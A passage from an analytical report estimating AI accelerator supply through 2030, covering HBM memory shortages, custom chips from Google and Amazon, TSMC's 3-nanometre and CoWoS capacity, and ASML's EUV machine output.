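The SK Hynix figures come from SK hynix (2026) and the last row from Micron (2026). The last row is the most informative because cars and embedded devices hardly use HBM and had been a poor business for Micron a year earlier.

By autumn 2026 ordinary DRAM had evidently become more profitable than HBM. 聯合新聞網's *美光：2027、2028年記憶體更缺* (2026) reports that Micron expected much higher HBM prices in 2027 to narrow the difference in margin between the two, which implies that HBM had the lower margin. SK Hynix likewise expected the price gap to shrink in 2027.

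The makers do not seem to have abandoned HBM in the meantime. Micron's HBM revenue grew faster than its total revenue in its summer quarter, and SK Hynix was using its newest plant to expand HBM4 production. The companies seldom disclose how they split wafers between HBM and other DRAM, so it is hard to say how many moved in either direction. The closest figure is HBM's share of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue, which rose from about 30% to 40% between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. HBM's share of wafers was probably lower, since it then earned more per wafer than other DRAM.

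Accelerator designers can also afford to pay more for memory. Nvidia's $24 billion of HBM in 2025 was about 13% of its data-centre revenue over roughly the same period. If the price had doubled, Nvidia's gross margin would have fallen by about 13 percentage points but stayed above 60%. Phone makers can absorb much less of a price increase. Samsung's mobile and networks business lost 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 because of rising costs, while its semiconductor division earned 106.5 trillion (Mathur, 2026, *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns*).

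### The wafers behind 10 million accelerators

Ten million accelerators with 288 gigabytes each need 2.88 billion gigabytes of HBM. If each matched the B300's speed, together they would equal 25 million H100e, more than all the accelerators sold through 2025.

The makers do not publish their yields or the number of dies they get from a wafer, so the following figures are assumptions. A memory die of 11 by 11 millimetres fits about 500 times on a wafer and holds three gigabytes. As before, 80% of the dies work and 89% of the stacks survive assembly. Of the finished accelerator packages, 95% are good. One wafer then supplies

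500 × 3 × 0.80 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 1,015 gigabytes,

or about 8.1 trillion bits, in working accelerators. The 10 million accelerators need 2.84 million wafers. If the world produces 2 million DRAM wafers a month, or 24 million a year, that is 12% of its output.

At a three-to-one ratio, the same wafers could have produced about 8.6 billion gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 540 million PCs with 16 gigabytes each.

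The result depends heavily on yield. If only half of the HBM dies, rather than 68%, end up in a working accelerator, the share rises to 16%. A trade ratio of four instead of three also gives about 16%, if an ordinary wafer still yields the same number of gigabytes. Base dies could add another twelfth.

On the original assumptions, each further 1% of the world's DRAM wafers is enough for about 850,000 accelerators, or 2.1 million H100e. So there is plenty of silicon that could become HBM, much as there was plenty of leading-edge logic in 2025. Using it for HBM requires outbidding other DRAM customers, and memory makers also need more equipment for grinding, stacking and testing.

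Accelerator designers can stretch the memory supply by using less per chip. Press reports in October 2026 said that Nvidia had switched some of its HBM from twelve layers to eight. SK Hynix explained such changes as a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年* (董, 2026). The 96 dies in a B300's eight twelve-layer stacks could instead make twelve eight-layer stacks. At eight stacks per accelerator, that is enough for 50% more accelerators, each with a third less memory unless the dies themselves hold more.

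### New plants arrive mostly from 2027

Memory makers can increase output somewhat by moving existing plants to finer processes, which fit more bits on a wafer. Micron expected this and other improvements to raise the industry's DRAM bit shipments by about 20% in 2026. But the gains from finer processes are shrinking, and larger increases require new buildings.

| Planned date | Maker | Project |
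|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | SK Hynix | M15X plant reaches full capacity, mainly for HBM4 |
| Early 2027 | Micron | HBM packaging plant in Singapore starts production |
| Mid-2027 | Micron | First Idaho plant produces its first wafers |
| Mid-2027 | Micron | Tongluo plant in Taiwan begins shipping in quantity |
| 2027 | SK Hynix | First phase of the Yongin site enters full operation |
| End of 2028 | Micron | Second Idaho plant begins operating |
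| 2030 or later | Micron | First New York plant supplies memory |

Samsung planned to spend 76.8 trillion won on its chip division in 2026, 62% more than in 2025, and far more in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). But 권 reports that Samsung does not expect the industry's extra spending in 2027 to add much to the memory supply in 2028.

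On Micron's schedules, a plant on which work begins after 2027 will add little memory before the end of 2030. The company planned to start building its second Idaho plant in 2026 and open it at the end of 2028. In New York it allowed about four years between breaking ground and the first supply. New plants then usually take several more quarters to reach full output. Makers can speed this up a little. In September 2025 Micron expected the first Idaho wafers in the second half of 2027, and three months later it moved the date to the middle of that year. Most of the extra spending it announced a year after that was for construction, to make more factory space available from late 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026).

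Epoch AI cites reports that some customers offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them. Micron has secured $32 billion of financial commitments from customers, mostly as cash deposits, which is more than the $27.4 billion it invested in its 2026 fiscal year. These contracts extend as far as 2031, according to 鲍 (2026), *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%，看不到供需平衡拐点*.

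The customers' money probably doesn't make plants open much sooner. SK Hynix had 98.7 trillion won of net cash in September 2026 and planned to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for the year, so it could pay for more construction itself. The customers mainly get a better place in the queue. Their commitments may still affect how much memory makers decide to build, because earlier expansions ended in gluts and heavy losses. Even with contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, SK Hynix says it will keep adjusting the size and timing of its investments to demand.

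### How long the makers expect the shortage to last

SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Its customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can deliver, and it describes its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029. Samsung expects the market to stay tight through 2028 and has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027. Micron expects both 2027 and 2028 to be tighter than 2026 and sees no date when supply will catch up.

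All three companies benefit when customers believe them, because a buyer who fears a long shortage will sign a longer contract at a higher price. SK Hynix's "sold out" claim about 2029 also includes volumes still under negotiation, and customers worried about supply may ask several makers for the same memory. SK Hynix says it checks customers' finances and supply chains before relying on their orders.

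The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 seem fairly reliable, since few plants can open by then beyond those memory makers have already announced. The forecast for 2029 and 2030 is much less reliable, because plants started in 2027 could be running by then and high prices may also reduce demand. By October 2026 memory prices were rising more slowly, partly because phone and PC makers were buying less.

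## 2025–2026: Custom accelerators from Google, Amazon and Meta

Nvidia competes for memory with some of its largest customers. Google and Amazon buy Nvidia GPUs but also design their own accelerators, known as custom accelerators, for their data centres. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have smaller programmes. Custom chips made up about a quarter of the computing power sold worldwide in 2025, and in 2026 Google's output seems to have grown faster than Nvidia's.

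### What a company saves with its own design

Google pays about $5,200 per H100e for the TPUv7, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's price. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, or $6,000 per H100e. Buyers of Nvidia's Blackwell paid about $15,000 per H100e in 2025.

Nvidia's profit accounts for most of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that the TPUv7 costs only about $2,200 per H100e to manufacture and the B200 about $2,600, so the two chips need components of similar value for the same computing power.

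Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects Trainium to save the company tens of billions of dollars in capital spending a year, according to ServerNews' *Глава Amazon допустил продажу собственных чипов сторонним заказчикам*. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, says servers with Google's own chips pay for themselves in less than a year, compared with less than two years for its AI servers overall (Liu, 2026, *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*). Both executives have an interest in promoting their companies' chips, and the payback period depends on the value Google assigns to computing it uses itself.

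The main drawback is that a company with its own chip has to provide an alternative to CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform that most AI developers write for.

### Who does what

Google designs the overall architecture of a TPU. Broadcom turns it into a physical layout, orders the dies and packaging from TSMC, and sells Google the finished chip. Broadcom also buys the memory and adds 15% to 20% to its price, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in ServerNews' *Заказы Google помогут MediaTek резко усилить позиции на рынке ИИ ASIC*.

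To avoid that markup, Google took over more of the work on the TPU 8t, its eighth-generation training chip. It designs the computing die and buys the HBM itself, while the Taiwanese firm MediaTek supplies a second die that handles data going in and out. Broadcom still has the 8i, the version for inference. (Some earlier reports had the two partners the other way round.)

Amazon does most of its chip design at Annapurna Labs, which it acquired. It also uses the design firms Marvell and Alchip, which reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs. Meta and OpenAI work with Broadcom. All these chips need memory from the same three makers.

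### How many TPUs

Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips averaged 2.5 H100e each, up from about 2.1 the quarter before, when Broadcom shipped 485,000.

Broadcom's revenue gives a rough check. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter from May to July, the closest one to You's, and 73% of that came from custom accelerators, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代 カスタムチップが性能でもGPUを凌駕*. Custom accelerators therefore brought in $12.2 billion. At Epoch AI's price range of $9,800 to $14,700 for a TPUv7, 800,000 chips would bring in $7.8 to $11.8 billion, which leaves $0.4 to $4.4 billion for Broadcom's other custom chips. The figures are consistent, but the check is weak because Epoch AI's method starts from the same revenue.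 Broadcom also sells some TPUs to the AI developer Anthropic in complete racks, so part of the revenue pays for other equipment.

Epoch AI estimates 2025 TPU spending at $12 billion, which would buy 2 to 3 million chips at the main models' prices of $4,100 and $6,000. The bank Mizuho gives a similar figure of 2.4 million, according to cnyes' *TPU海嘯來襲！谷歌自研晶片將衝3500萬顆 HBM、聯發科與博通迎重估*. At the TPUv7's price per H100e, $12 billion would buy about 2.3 million H100e, but this is only approximate because most of the year's chips were older models.

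Mizuho's estimate of 4.3 million TPUs for 2026 looks too high. Broadcom forecast 30% more AI chip revenue for its next quarter, which suggests shipments of about 1 million TPUs. If it shipped no more in the first quarter than in the second, its total for the year is at most about 2.8 million. Counterpoint expects another 400,000 from MediaTek. Google's total would then be about 3 million chips, or 7 million H100e. For the total to reach 4.3 million, Broadcom would have had to ship more than 2 million in the fourth quarter.

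Forecasts for later years differ much more. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects 8 to 9 million TPUs in 2027, 14 to 15 million in 2028 and 16 to 18 million in 2029, according to UDN's *Google壯大搶輝達地盤 TPU出貨看到2029年 聯發科、博通受惠*. Mizuho expects over 35 million in 2028.

Mizuho's forecast of 35 million TPUs is hard to believe because they would take up so much of TSMC's packaging capacity. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports an estimate by the research firm DIGITIMES that Broadcom and MediaTek will need 393,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027. If those wafers yield Kuo's 8 to 9 million TPUs, each yields 20 to 23. At that rate, 35 million TPUs would take 1.5 to 1.7 million wafers. One investment firm expects TSMC's capacity to grow from 180,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 to 220,000 a month at the end of 2028, which would total about 2.4 million wafers over 2028. Google would need about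 two thirds of that, and more if TPU packages get larger, even though Nvidia is TSMC's largest packaging customer.

### Trainium and the view from above

Since Amazon announced its figure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, Epoch AI has used its satellite study of the two Anthropic campuses only as a check. Epoch now estimates that at the end of 2025, about 714,000 of the chips were running at the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 at the one in Mississippi.

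Going from two campuses to a world total takes two assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that the campuses held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all those in existence. With the middle of each range,

1.034 million / 0.775 / 0.75 = 1.8 million.

Epoch AI's simulation gives a total of 1.9 million Trainium2 chips, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that range and would mean that the two campuses held almost three quarters of all Trainium2 chips. The satellite images give a good minimum, but the total depends on how many chips are outside those campuses.

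Epoch AI uses analysts' production estimates to assign about 300,000 of the 1.4 million chips to 2024, 450,000 to the first half of 2025 and 650,000 to the second half. That is roughly 0.2 million H100e in 2024 and 0.7 million in 2025. The total could be off by perhaps 10%, and the split between periods by more. Amazon also deployed between 200,000 and 1 million older chips in 2024, but each counts as only about 0.2 H100e.

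There is no comparable figure for 2026. Amazon began shipping Trainium3 at the start of the year and had sold nearly all of its capacity by spring. Jassy says Amazon's chip business would have revenue of about $50 billion a year if it sold its chips outright. That figure includes Graviton, an ordinary server processor, so it can't be converted into a number of accelerators.

### Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI

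Meta's accelerator is called MTIA and Microsoft's Maia. Epoch AI judges that both companies make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon.

Meta paid Broadcom about $987 million in 2024, which roughly limits how many custom chips it could have bought. At the $2,700 to $6,000 that Google paid for each of that year's main TPUs, the money would buy 160,000 to 370,000 chips. The real number was probably lower, because Broadcom also sells networking chips. Counterpoint attributes 64% of that year's custom AI server chips to Google and 36% to Amazon, which leaves none for Meta. UDN's *客製化晶片放量 市調機構：ASIC 出貨量到2027年將成長三倍* reports that Counterpoint expects both Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia to reach substantial volumes by 2027. Converting Meta's chips to H100e would be guesswork without a breakdown by model.

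OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeño, began shipping between May and July 2026. Broadcom has not disclosed the number of chips, but it has said that more than 5 gigawatts of the next version could be deployed in 2028.

### Each designer's share

The table gives rough figures for 2025. The Nvidia figure is based on the roughly 2.2 million Blackwell GPUs that Epoch AI's model implies for February to October, scaled up to a full year, plus about 1 million Hopper chips, many of them weak H20s. The AMD figure is based on the $3.8 to $5.4 billion of accelerator revenue that You et al. estimate for the first nine months, also scaled up to a full year, and assumes the same price per H100e as Blackwell. The figures for Huawei, which sells its Ascend chips mainly in China, also come from You et al.

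| Designer | Chips sold in 2025 | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 4 million | 8 million | 67% |
| Google | 2–3 million | 2.3 million | 19% |
| Amazon | 1.1 million | 0.7 million | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.8 million | 0.5 million | 4% |
| AMD | 0.2–0.5 million | 0.4 million | 3% |

The total of about 12 million H100e is consistent with Epoch AI's "over 10 million". Nvidia's share could be a few points higher, since Epoch AI's Blackwell count was about 15% below Huang's. AMD's share could be too low, because AMD probably charged less than Nvidia for the same computing power.

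Google's AI chip output rose relative to Nvidia's in 2026. Jacobs reports in *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* that the brokerage Fubon estimates Nvidia supplied 8.2 million data-centre GPUs that year. That is about 2 million a quarter, or 5 million H100e if most were Blackwells. Broadcom's 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter equalled 40% of that quarterly figure, whereas Google's output in 2025 was 29% of Nvidia's.

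### Do custom chips add to supply?

TPUs and GPUs compete for TSMC's limited supply of wafers and packaging slots, so a new line of chips doesn't necessarily add to the total supply. Jassy says in Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026) that all makers of advanced chips depend on one supplier, which has a limited yearly output and gives each of them an allocation. Amazon's chip chief, Peter DeSantis, says TSMC's capacity is one of the main obstacles to making more Trainium chips.

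Broadcom also can't supply as much as its customers want in 2027. It expects its AI chip revenue to double that year and again in 2028, and has secured wafers, substrates and memory for both years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028*. Much of what Broadcom has reserved would presumably have gone to Nvidia or AMD otherwise.

Custom chips can even reduce the total computing power produced. Trainium2 has 96 gigabytes of memory, half as much as a B200, but only about a quarter of its computing power. It therefore uses about 145 gigabytes per H100e, compared with 77 for the B200. The memory in the 1.1 million Trainium2 chips sold in 2025 would have been enough for 550,000 B200s, with almost twice the computing power. The difference is about 650,000 H100e, or 5% of world output that year. This estimate somewhat overstates the loss, because extra memory helps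 with inference and because packaging limited production more than memory did early in the year.

A better chip design can add to supply by getting more computing from the same memory. Amazon's chip architect Ron Diamant says Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, will have 10 times the computing performance and twice the memory of Trainium3, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target*. That would be five times as much computing per gigabyte, though the gain in H100e would be smaller if Amazon is comparing Trainium4 at a lower numerical precision. Nvidia improves its chips too, so a custom chip adds to supply only to the extent that it provides more computing from the same inputs than the GPU it replaces.

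Packaging outside TSMC more clearly adds capacity. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use Intel's packaging for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google to use it for the ninth-generation TPU a year later. These chips still need HBM and leading-edge wafers, so the extra packaging adds few accelerators as long as memory supply limits production.

Demand for custom chips may also persuade TSMC to add capacity. The investment firm mentioned earlier raised its forecast of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2027 from 170,000 to 180,000 wafers a month because of orders for TPUs and Trainium, according to UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*. Nvidia's orders might have led to some of that 6% increase anyway. Custom chips mostly change who receives the world's computing power, with little effect on the total.

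### Who receives the chips

Google decides where its own TPUs go, while a company that buys from Nvidia competes with every other customer for each shipment. If Google had put half of Broadcom's third-quarter shipments into one project, that project would have received 1 million H100e. An Nvidia customer would have needed about a fifth of Nvidia's output that quarter to get as much.

By the end of 2025, Amazon's New Carlisle campus held about half of all Trainium2 chips delivered (714,000 of 1.4 million), and one developer used them.

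But owners also have reasons to let others use their chips. Anthropic is acquiring about 1 million TPUv7s, including about 400,000 directly from Broadcom. Amazon plans to sell Trainium to other companies from late 2027, and Jassy expects to review each year how many to sell. A sale brings in revenue immediately, but he says a chip earns more over five or six years in Amazon's cloud.

Kuo expects OpenAI to want about 12 million TPUs over 2028 and 2029 and Anthropic about 14 million, out of 30 to 33 million in total. If he is right, Anthropic alone would take more than 40%, and Google would have about a fifth or less left for itself and all its other customers. Anthropic's order is for the 8i, the inference chip, so most of Anthropic's TPUs would probably run finished models rather than be used in a single training run.

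## 2026: Scarce 3-nanometre wafers and TSMC's expansion plans

In 2025 accelerators used only about 12% of TSMC's leading-edge wafers, so logic wafers looked like the one plentiful input. Most of that year's accelerators came from 5-nanometre-class lines. In 2026 the main accelerator families moved at almost the same time to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, where phone and PC chips already used most of the capacity.

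### Every new accelerator needs the same process

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, 2026) describes the shift of AI chips to N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Nvidia moved from Blackwell, a 5-nanometre-class chip, to Rubin on N3. Google's TPUv7 and its successors, Amazon's Trainium3, AMD's MI350X and Meta's MTIA also use N3. So do many of the chips around the accelerator, including Nvidia's Vera processor and the switches that connect GPUs.

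They estimate that AI chips will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures are not directly comparable with the 12%, because they cover a single process and include processors and networking chips. But the 12% overstated how flexible the supply was. TSMC can't make a chip designed for N3 on a 5-nanometre line without a redesign, so spare 5-nanometre wafers are of little use for making Rubin.

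In the same analysis, phones use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If phones make up three quarters to all of the non-AI share, total N3 output is about 1.1 to 1.4 million wafers a year, or 90,000 to 120,000 a month.

*Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia has secured over 70% of N3 capacity by 2027 because it committed earlier than Google and Amazon. If AI chips take 86% of that capacity, about 16% is left for AI chips other than Nvidia's. But the 8 to 9 million TPUs that Ming-Chi Kuo expects in 2027 would need roughly 600,000 wafers at SemiAnalysis's rate of about 14 TPUs per wafer. For those wafers to be 16% of N3 output, output would have to be about three times its 2026 level. At least one of these figures is probably too high.

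### Taking wafers from phones

AI companies can outbid phone makers for some of the existing supply. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the phone wafers would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUv7s. The 700,000 Rubins would equal about 9% of the brokerage Fubon's estimate for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs in 2026.

That is only 6.4 Rubins per wafer. A wafer with 28 good H100-size dies would be enough for 14, since each Rubin uses two. Lower yields on N3 and the Vera processors and switches that go with each GPU probably explain the difference.

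AI companies can get a one-time increase in N3 supply by taking over wafers now used for phone chips. When AI's share of N3 rises from 60% to 86%, AI chips get 43% more wafers without any new fabs. Going from 86% to 100% would add only another 16%. After that, AI's supply of N3 wafers can grow only as fast as TSMC's total N3 output.

It is also unclear how readily phone makers will give up N3 wafers. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis saw signs that phone sales would fall by more than 10% because memory had become expensive. But N3 chips mostly go into expensive phones, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that high-end phones were still doing better than the rest (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC's smartphone revenue fell in the first two quarters of the year, then rose 10% in the third, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another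 sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Some of that rise may come from phones moving to the newer 2-nanometre process, N2, which would free N3 wafers even as phone revenue grew.

### How large the shortage was

Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Wei telling investors in January 2026 that cloud companies considered TSMC's silicon the bottleneck and had planned their power supply years earlier. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* cites a report that TSMC had turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more chips. The article also cites Wei as saying that TSMC's most advanced lines could meet only a third of demand. According to UDN, a broker's report in June put the gap between TSMC's supply and demand in 2027 at just 15% to 20%.

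The one-third figure probably counts what customers ask for, which is more than they would buy. If Nvidia and Broadcom both expect to supply the same data centre, both ask TSMC for the wafers. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he believed each customer's number, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres before it commits money to new plants.

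Views also differ on which input was scarcest. In March, SemiAnalysis thought that N3 wafers had become the main limit and that CoWoS was easing. In July, Wei said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. Epoch AI considered memory the bottleneck. These views conflict less than they seem to, because TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have. Neither wafers nor packaging has much spare capacity, so a small unexpected change in yields or orders can make either one the limit. More N3 wafers alone would therefore have added few accelerators in 2026.

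### TSMC's spending and new fabs

TSMC invested $101 billion in plants and equipment from 2023 to 2025. It planned to invest $52 to $56 billion in 2026, then raised that in July to $60 to $64 billion. It plans to spend 70% to 80% of this on advanced processes, and 10% to 20% on packaging, testing, masks and other items.

In October TSMC left its capital spending budget unchanged and again said it would spend more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September. To reach the budget, it would have to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than in the third.

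Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports an average analyst forecast of $75 billion for TSMC's spending in 2027, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. If wafer capacity still grows about half as fast as spending, it would grow 11% to 24% a year as spending rises from $62 billion to between $75 billion and $90 billion. The 2024 projection assumed 5% to 20%.

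TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target. It made an exception for N3 and announced three fabs in April 2026, then a fourth in October. The October dates come from UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). The last column adds the one to two years that Wei says a new fab needs to ramp up.

| N3 fab | Volume production begins | Full output |
|---|---|---|
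| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 | first half of 2028 to first half of 2029 |
| Arizona, second fab | third quarter of 2027 | third quarter of 2028 to third quarter of 2029 |
| Tainan, additional fab | first half of 2028 | first half of 2029 to first half of 2030 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 | 2029 to 2030 |

Until these fabs open, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre machines to N3 and moving some production steps to other fabs with spare capacity. Chiam and colleagues expect these measures to raise N3 output above the lines' nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

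N2 entered volume production at the end of 2025, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. It brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, and TSMC expects N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. The added N2 capacity helps accelerator makers even before many of them use N2, because phone makers that switch to it free up N3 wafers. TSMC plans to start volume production of the next process, A14, in 2028.

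Plans for the years after 2028 are larger but vaguer. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the extra money would probably pay for four or more fabs, including packaging plants, but gave no schedule. TSMC is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and has sent a team to assess sites in Texas. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) reports about 20 plants under construction worldwide, compared with the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market.

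Tom's Hardware reported that Cliff Hou, a senior operations executive at TSMC, said the company's expected equipment needs had grown to 1.9 times its original estimate in the six months to July. The midpoint of TSMC's 2026 budget range rose by only about 15% between January and July, so most of the extra machines are probably for 2027 and later.

### How late a decision can still matter for 2030

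Wei says building a fab takes two to three years and ramping it up takes another one to two. TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab by April 2026, but it doesn't expect volume production there until well over a year later, because it first has to install the machines and get them to work together.

For a training run that starts in mid-2030, TSMC has to complete the last wafers by roughly the end of 2029 to leave time for packaging and installation. For a fab to be at full output by then, TSMC must have begun building it between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026. A fab begun in 2027 could contribute its first wafers, but one begun in 2028 would be too late to supply the run.

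The four N3 fabs in the table and the 2027 N2 expansion can therefore greatly affect accelerator production by 2030. Most of the $100 billion for Arizona will probably affect production only after 2030, unless TSMC starts construction very soon.

Packaging lines take less time to build, especially in an existing building. TSMC is closing two old fabs that process smaller wafers and will reuse the space. UDN's *AI 加速器需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預期* reports that a broker expects TSMC to use such sites for packaging. The machines take up to eight months to arrive, and engineers must then install and test them. GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, agreed in autumn 2026 to make interposers for TSMC and expects to increase production in the first half of 2028, about a year and a half later. At that pace, a packaging line that TSMC orders in early 2028 could still supply the 2030 run.

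### Conflicting figures for CoWoS

Forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity differ widely, and press reports often don't specify whether a number is a yearly average or a year-end rate. Tom's Hardware cites estimates from the research firm TrendForce. TecnoAndroid (2026) relays figures from the Taiwanese press. UDN reports two forecasts from brokers and DIGITIMES's estimate of what customers will need.

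| Forecast | Wafers per month, 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker, February 2026 | 140,000, year-end | 170,000, year-end | |
| Broker, June 2026 | | 180,000, year-end | 220,000, year-end |
| Taiwanese press | 130,000, year-end | | 260,000, year-end |
| TrendForce | 106,000, probably average | 227,000, probably year-end | |
| DIGITIMES, demand only | | 180,000, average | |

TrendForce's figures appear to mix annual averages with year-end capacity. If capacity grows steadily from 66,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to between 130,000 and 140,000 a year later, the average for 2026 is 98,000 to 103,000, close to TrendForce's 106,000. Its 227,000 for 2027 fits much better as a year-end figure. For that to be the average, capacity would have to rise from 140,000 to 314,000 by December 2027, far above even the highest forecast for the end of 2028. Reading both numbers as averages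 would suggest that packaging output more than doubles in 2027, when the likely increase is 50% to 80%.

Forecasts for the end of 2027 still differ, from the June broker's 180,000 wafers a month to TrendForce's 227,000. TrendForce's forecast is more recent, and forecasts rose during 2026 as TSMC ordered more machines. TrendForce also calls its figure a target, which TSMC might miss. The broker's numbers would give an average of about 160,000 wafers a month in 2027, 11% less than DIGITIMES says customers will need.

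The estimates for 2028 may differ partly because some include CoPoS, a version of CoWoS that uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers. TSMC has built a pilot line and expects production in a couple of years. The June broker estimates CoPoS capacity at 20,000 to 30,000 a month but is unsure whether production will begin in 2028 or 2029. Adding that capacity to the broker's 220,000 would bring the total close to the 260,000 reported in the Taiwanese press.

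Panels matter because packages are growing, so fewer fit on each wafer. TSMC plans to make packages of 9.5 reticles, with room for 12 or more memory stacks, at its new plant in Chiayi. A square interposer of that size is 90 millimetres on a side, and only five fit on a wafer, compared with 29 of the H100's size. If TSMC made only these larger packages, 260,000 wafers a month would hold 1.3 million of them, fewer than the 1.9 million H100-size packages that the 66,000 wafers a month of late 2025 could have held.

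### The supply of lithography machines

New fabs need machines that print the finest layers of a chip with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier, and it sells to memory makers as well as TSMC and its rivals. ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025. Its *Press Release Financial Results Q2 2026* (2026) gives a capacity of around 65 for 2026, with 30% more planned for 2027 and another 30% under consideration for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

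ASML can add this capacity in its existing buildings, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), but customers had booked nearly all of its EUV output through 2027. By October, ASML expected demand to exceed its planned output in 2027 and 2028 and was looking for ways to build more in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, because it works with equipment suppliers well in advance.

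Kandek (2026) summarises Patel's estimate of how much AI hardware these EUV machines can support. Making enough Rubin GPUs to draw one gigawatt takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Each wafer has several layers that need EUV, so together they require about 2 million passes through the machines. Assuming 4 passes per memory wafer and 14 per 5-nanometre wafer, each N3 wafer needs about 22.

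Patel estimates that 3.5 machines can handle those 2 million exposures in a year. With about 700 machines in place by 2030, the world could make

700 / 3.5 = 200 gigawatts

of AI chips a year. Patel assumed that ASML would reach a little over 100 machines a year only by 2030, so its newer plans allow slightly more. If 300 machines were in use at the start of 2026, and ASML ships 65, 85 and then 110 in each of the next three years, there will be 780 at the end of 2030, enough for about 220 gigawatts. Only machines installed by about the middle of 2029 could help with the 2030 run, and there would be about 615 of those.

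The estimate of 3.5 machines per gigawatt assumes a conservative speed. It implies 570,000 exposures per machine a year, or 65 an hour, while ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour. Machines stop for maintenance, older ones are slower, and some layers need longer exposures, but a 3.5-fold gap seems large. At 130 exposures an hour, the same machines could support twice as many gigawatts. ASML's next model, due in early 2027, handles 260 wafers an hour, and the company also sells upgrades for machines already in use.

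Producing 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year would require every EUV machine in the world, leaving none for phones, PCs or ordinary memory. It would also take 11 million N3 wafers a year, eight to ten times the output in 2026, to make 70 million Rubins at 6.4 GPUs per wafer. If nine packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, packaging them would take 650,000 wafers a month, two and a half times the highest forecast for the end of 2028. Fabs, packaging and memory are therefore likely to limit production well before all the EUV machines are making AI chips.

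EUV supply limits how fast the other parts of the industry can grow. An increase from 300 machines to 780 in five years is about 21% a year, close to the growth in wafer capacity that TSMC's spending suggests. The computing power of accelerators sold has grown 2.5-fold a year. Faster EUV machines can account for a small part of the difference, but most of it has to come from better chips and from shifting capacity away from other products.

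### Intel, Samsung and the outside packagers

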